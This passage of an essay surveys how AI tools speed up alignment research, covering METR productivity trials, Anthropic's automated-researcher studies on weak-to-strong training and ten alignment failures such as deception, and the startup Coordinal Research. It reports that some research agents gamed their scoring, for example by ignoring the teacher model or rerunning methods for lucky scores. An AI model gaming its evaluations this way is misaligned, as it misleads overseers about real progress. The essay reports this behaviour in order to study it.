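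The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work. But someone who can read ten times faster will probably read more. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and studies their effect on research, analysed how this affects productivity estimates. If the researcher still spends 20% of the time reading but gets through ten times as many papers, the same month's work would take 2.8 times as long without the tool (0.8 + 0.2 × 10). But many of the extra papers were not worth the time it would have taken to read them without the tool.

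Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is between the two figures, 1.2 and 2.8. The Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, gives 10^0.2, or about 1.6. It assumes that extra reading can partly make up for a shortage of other work.

Progress may also grow more slowly than output, which was Thibodeau's point about choosing objectives. If a researcher runs 120 experiments a year instead of 100, but the 20 extra experiments test ideas half as promising, progress rises by only 10%.

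### Evidence from programmers and researchers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date because the models have changed so much, but the developers' mistake is still a reason not to judge a tool by asking its users.

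METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

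In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers find a saving of only 10%.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also looked at seven people whose answers put their gain at ten times or more. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was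 confident that both had overstated their gains.

Another approach estimates the speedup from how much people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that AI sped up nothing else. The Cobb–Douglas formula then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, because AI probably helps more with routine code than with important code. If AI-written code is also longer than it needs to be, the gain could be close to 2. Because AI research also needs computing power, Kwa calculated that even the 2.8-fold gain might speed up the research as a whole by only about 1.8 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis.

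None of this is specific to alignment. One alignment team built a system to speed up its own research, but Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that the system "turned out to not be valuable" for that purpose, though it was useful for collecting examples of how automated research goes wrong. This is one team's judgement of its own software, but it dates from October 2026, when models were far better than those available at the hackathon.

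### From reading aids to agents

The hackathon's two winning tools left the research to a person, whereas an agent can propose and run experiments itself. Because an agent covers most of the work on a project, it could speed up research more. A person still has to pick the question, decide what counts as success and check the answer.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of nine such agents, all copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Their task was to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

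gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% at best, a trained model that gets 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days on four methods from earlier work. The agents reached 0.97, or 79.4% in this example, in five further days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

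This was a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much faster a researcher becomes. Two people working around the clock for a week would total only 336 hours. The agents could also submit ideas repeatedly to a server that returned a score, and few alignment problems have such automatic scoring. Anthropic said it had chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

The best method also worked on new data, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method made the coding results worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also gamed the test. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified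 such entries.

### Ten alignment failures

In a second, broader Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

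Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%, so the agents had to improve on every test. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept another test hidden from the agents.

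The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

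The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raises it somewhat. The check on general ability was also loose, since a model could lose about 11 points on a test and still pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions.

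Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is much more encouraging than the failed transfer in the first study, although the agent had been optimising for this same kind of audit.

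The remaining work may be the hardest to automate, because these agents need a test to improve against, and there is no test for a failure that nobody has noticed. Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which ones matter. The Anthropic studies don't contradict this, since people chose the problems and the tests in both.

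Checking takes time as well. The agents in the second study wrote up 1,601 methods, and spending 15 minutes on each would take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Chen and colleagues used other AI models to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance.

### Thibodeau and Coordinal Research

After the hackathon, Thibodeau also moved from working on an assistant inside a code editor to working on software that carries out research. In early 2025, Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, a machine learning researcher, began working together on Coordinal Research. They planned to build tools for alignment researchers as well as systems that do alignment research themselves.

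Thibodeau posted the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum as jacquesthibs. A tool called Seed would help a researcher refine an idea, connect it to open questions and produce a specification and some starting code. A second system would take a research plan, read the background material, write the software, evaluate the results and draft a report. Coordinal had demos of both and a list of more than 400 open questions to try. It was spending about $100 per research target, excluding the cost of graphics processors.

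Coordinal had trouble raising money from the start. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected it because the fund could not support for-profit organisations. The founders had changed their plans to a non-profit two weeks earlier, too late for that round. Donors on Manifund gave $125,062, including a single donation of $85,000. Mehta later told the donors that Coordinal had become a for-profit company after all, and that if it were sold, Manifund would pass the proceeds on to them in proportion to their gifts.

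Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October 2025, and Mehta continued. In early 2026 Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing to improve the system's results on seven AI research tasks, and the average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 in a month. But a friend who tried the web application couldn't work out how to use it. In April a funder turned down a $1 million budget, and Mehta wound the company down. It is not known whether Coordinal's tools helped any alignment researcher work faster.

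### The objection about capabilities

A system that can run alignment experiments can usually run other machine learning experiments too, so it might help people build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to make that AI safe. Capabilities researchers might even benefit more, because they often have a clear score to improve, while alignment problems are often "fuzzier", as Anthropic notes.

Coordinal answered that companies were already building such tools for capabilities work, and that safety researchers would fall further behind if they adopted the tools later. Thibodeau, writing as jacquesthibs, also said that Coordinal would keep its core software private, give access only to vetted alignment researchers, and publish only the results.

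Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the necessary safety work will take six years at today's pace, and dangerous AI will arrive in five. If a new tool doubles the speed of safety work alone, the work will finish in three years, two years before dangerous AI arrives. If the tool also makes dangerous AI arrive in two and a half years, the safety work will finish six months late. But if capabilities researchers would have had an equally good tool anyway, safety researchers who refuse to use one will finish three and a half years late instead of six months late.

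Coordinal's history supports its claim that others would build these tools, since Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, overtook an early version of Coordinal's software. This also weakens the case for Coordinal, because safety researchers could use Claude Code without anyone building them a separate system.

A better test would give the same tool to safety and capabilities teams in a random order, then have reviewers judge the value of their work without knowing which teams had the tool. Larger gains for the capabilities teams would support the objection, unless they already had something just as good. Records of who used each tool, and what they would otherwise have used, would help show whether they did. Coordinal's argument against waiting would be much stronger if safety teams gained a lot from tools that capabilities teams had been using for months.
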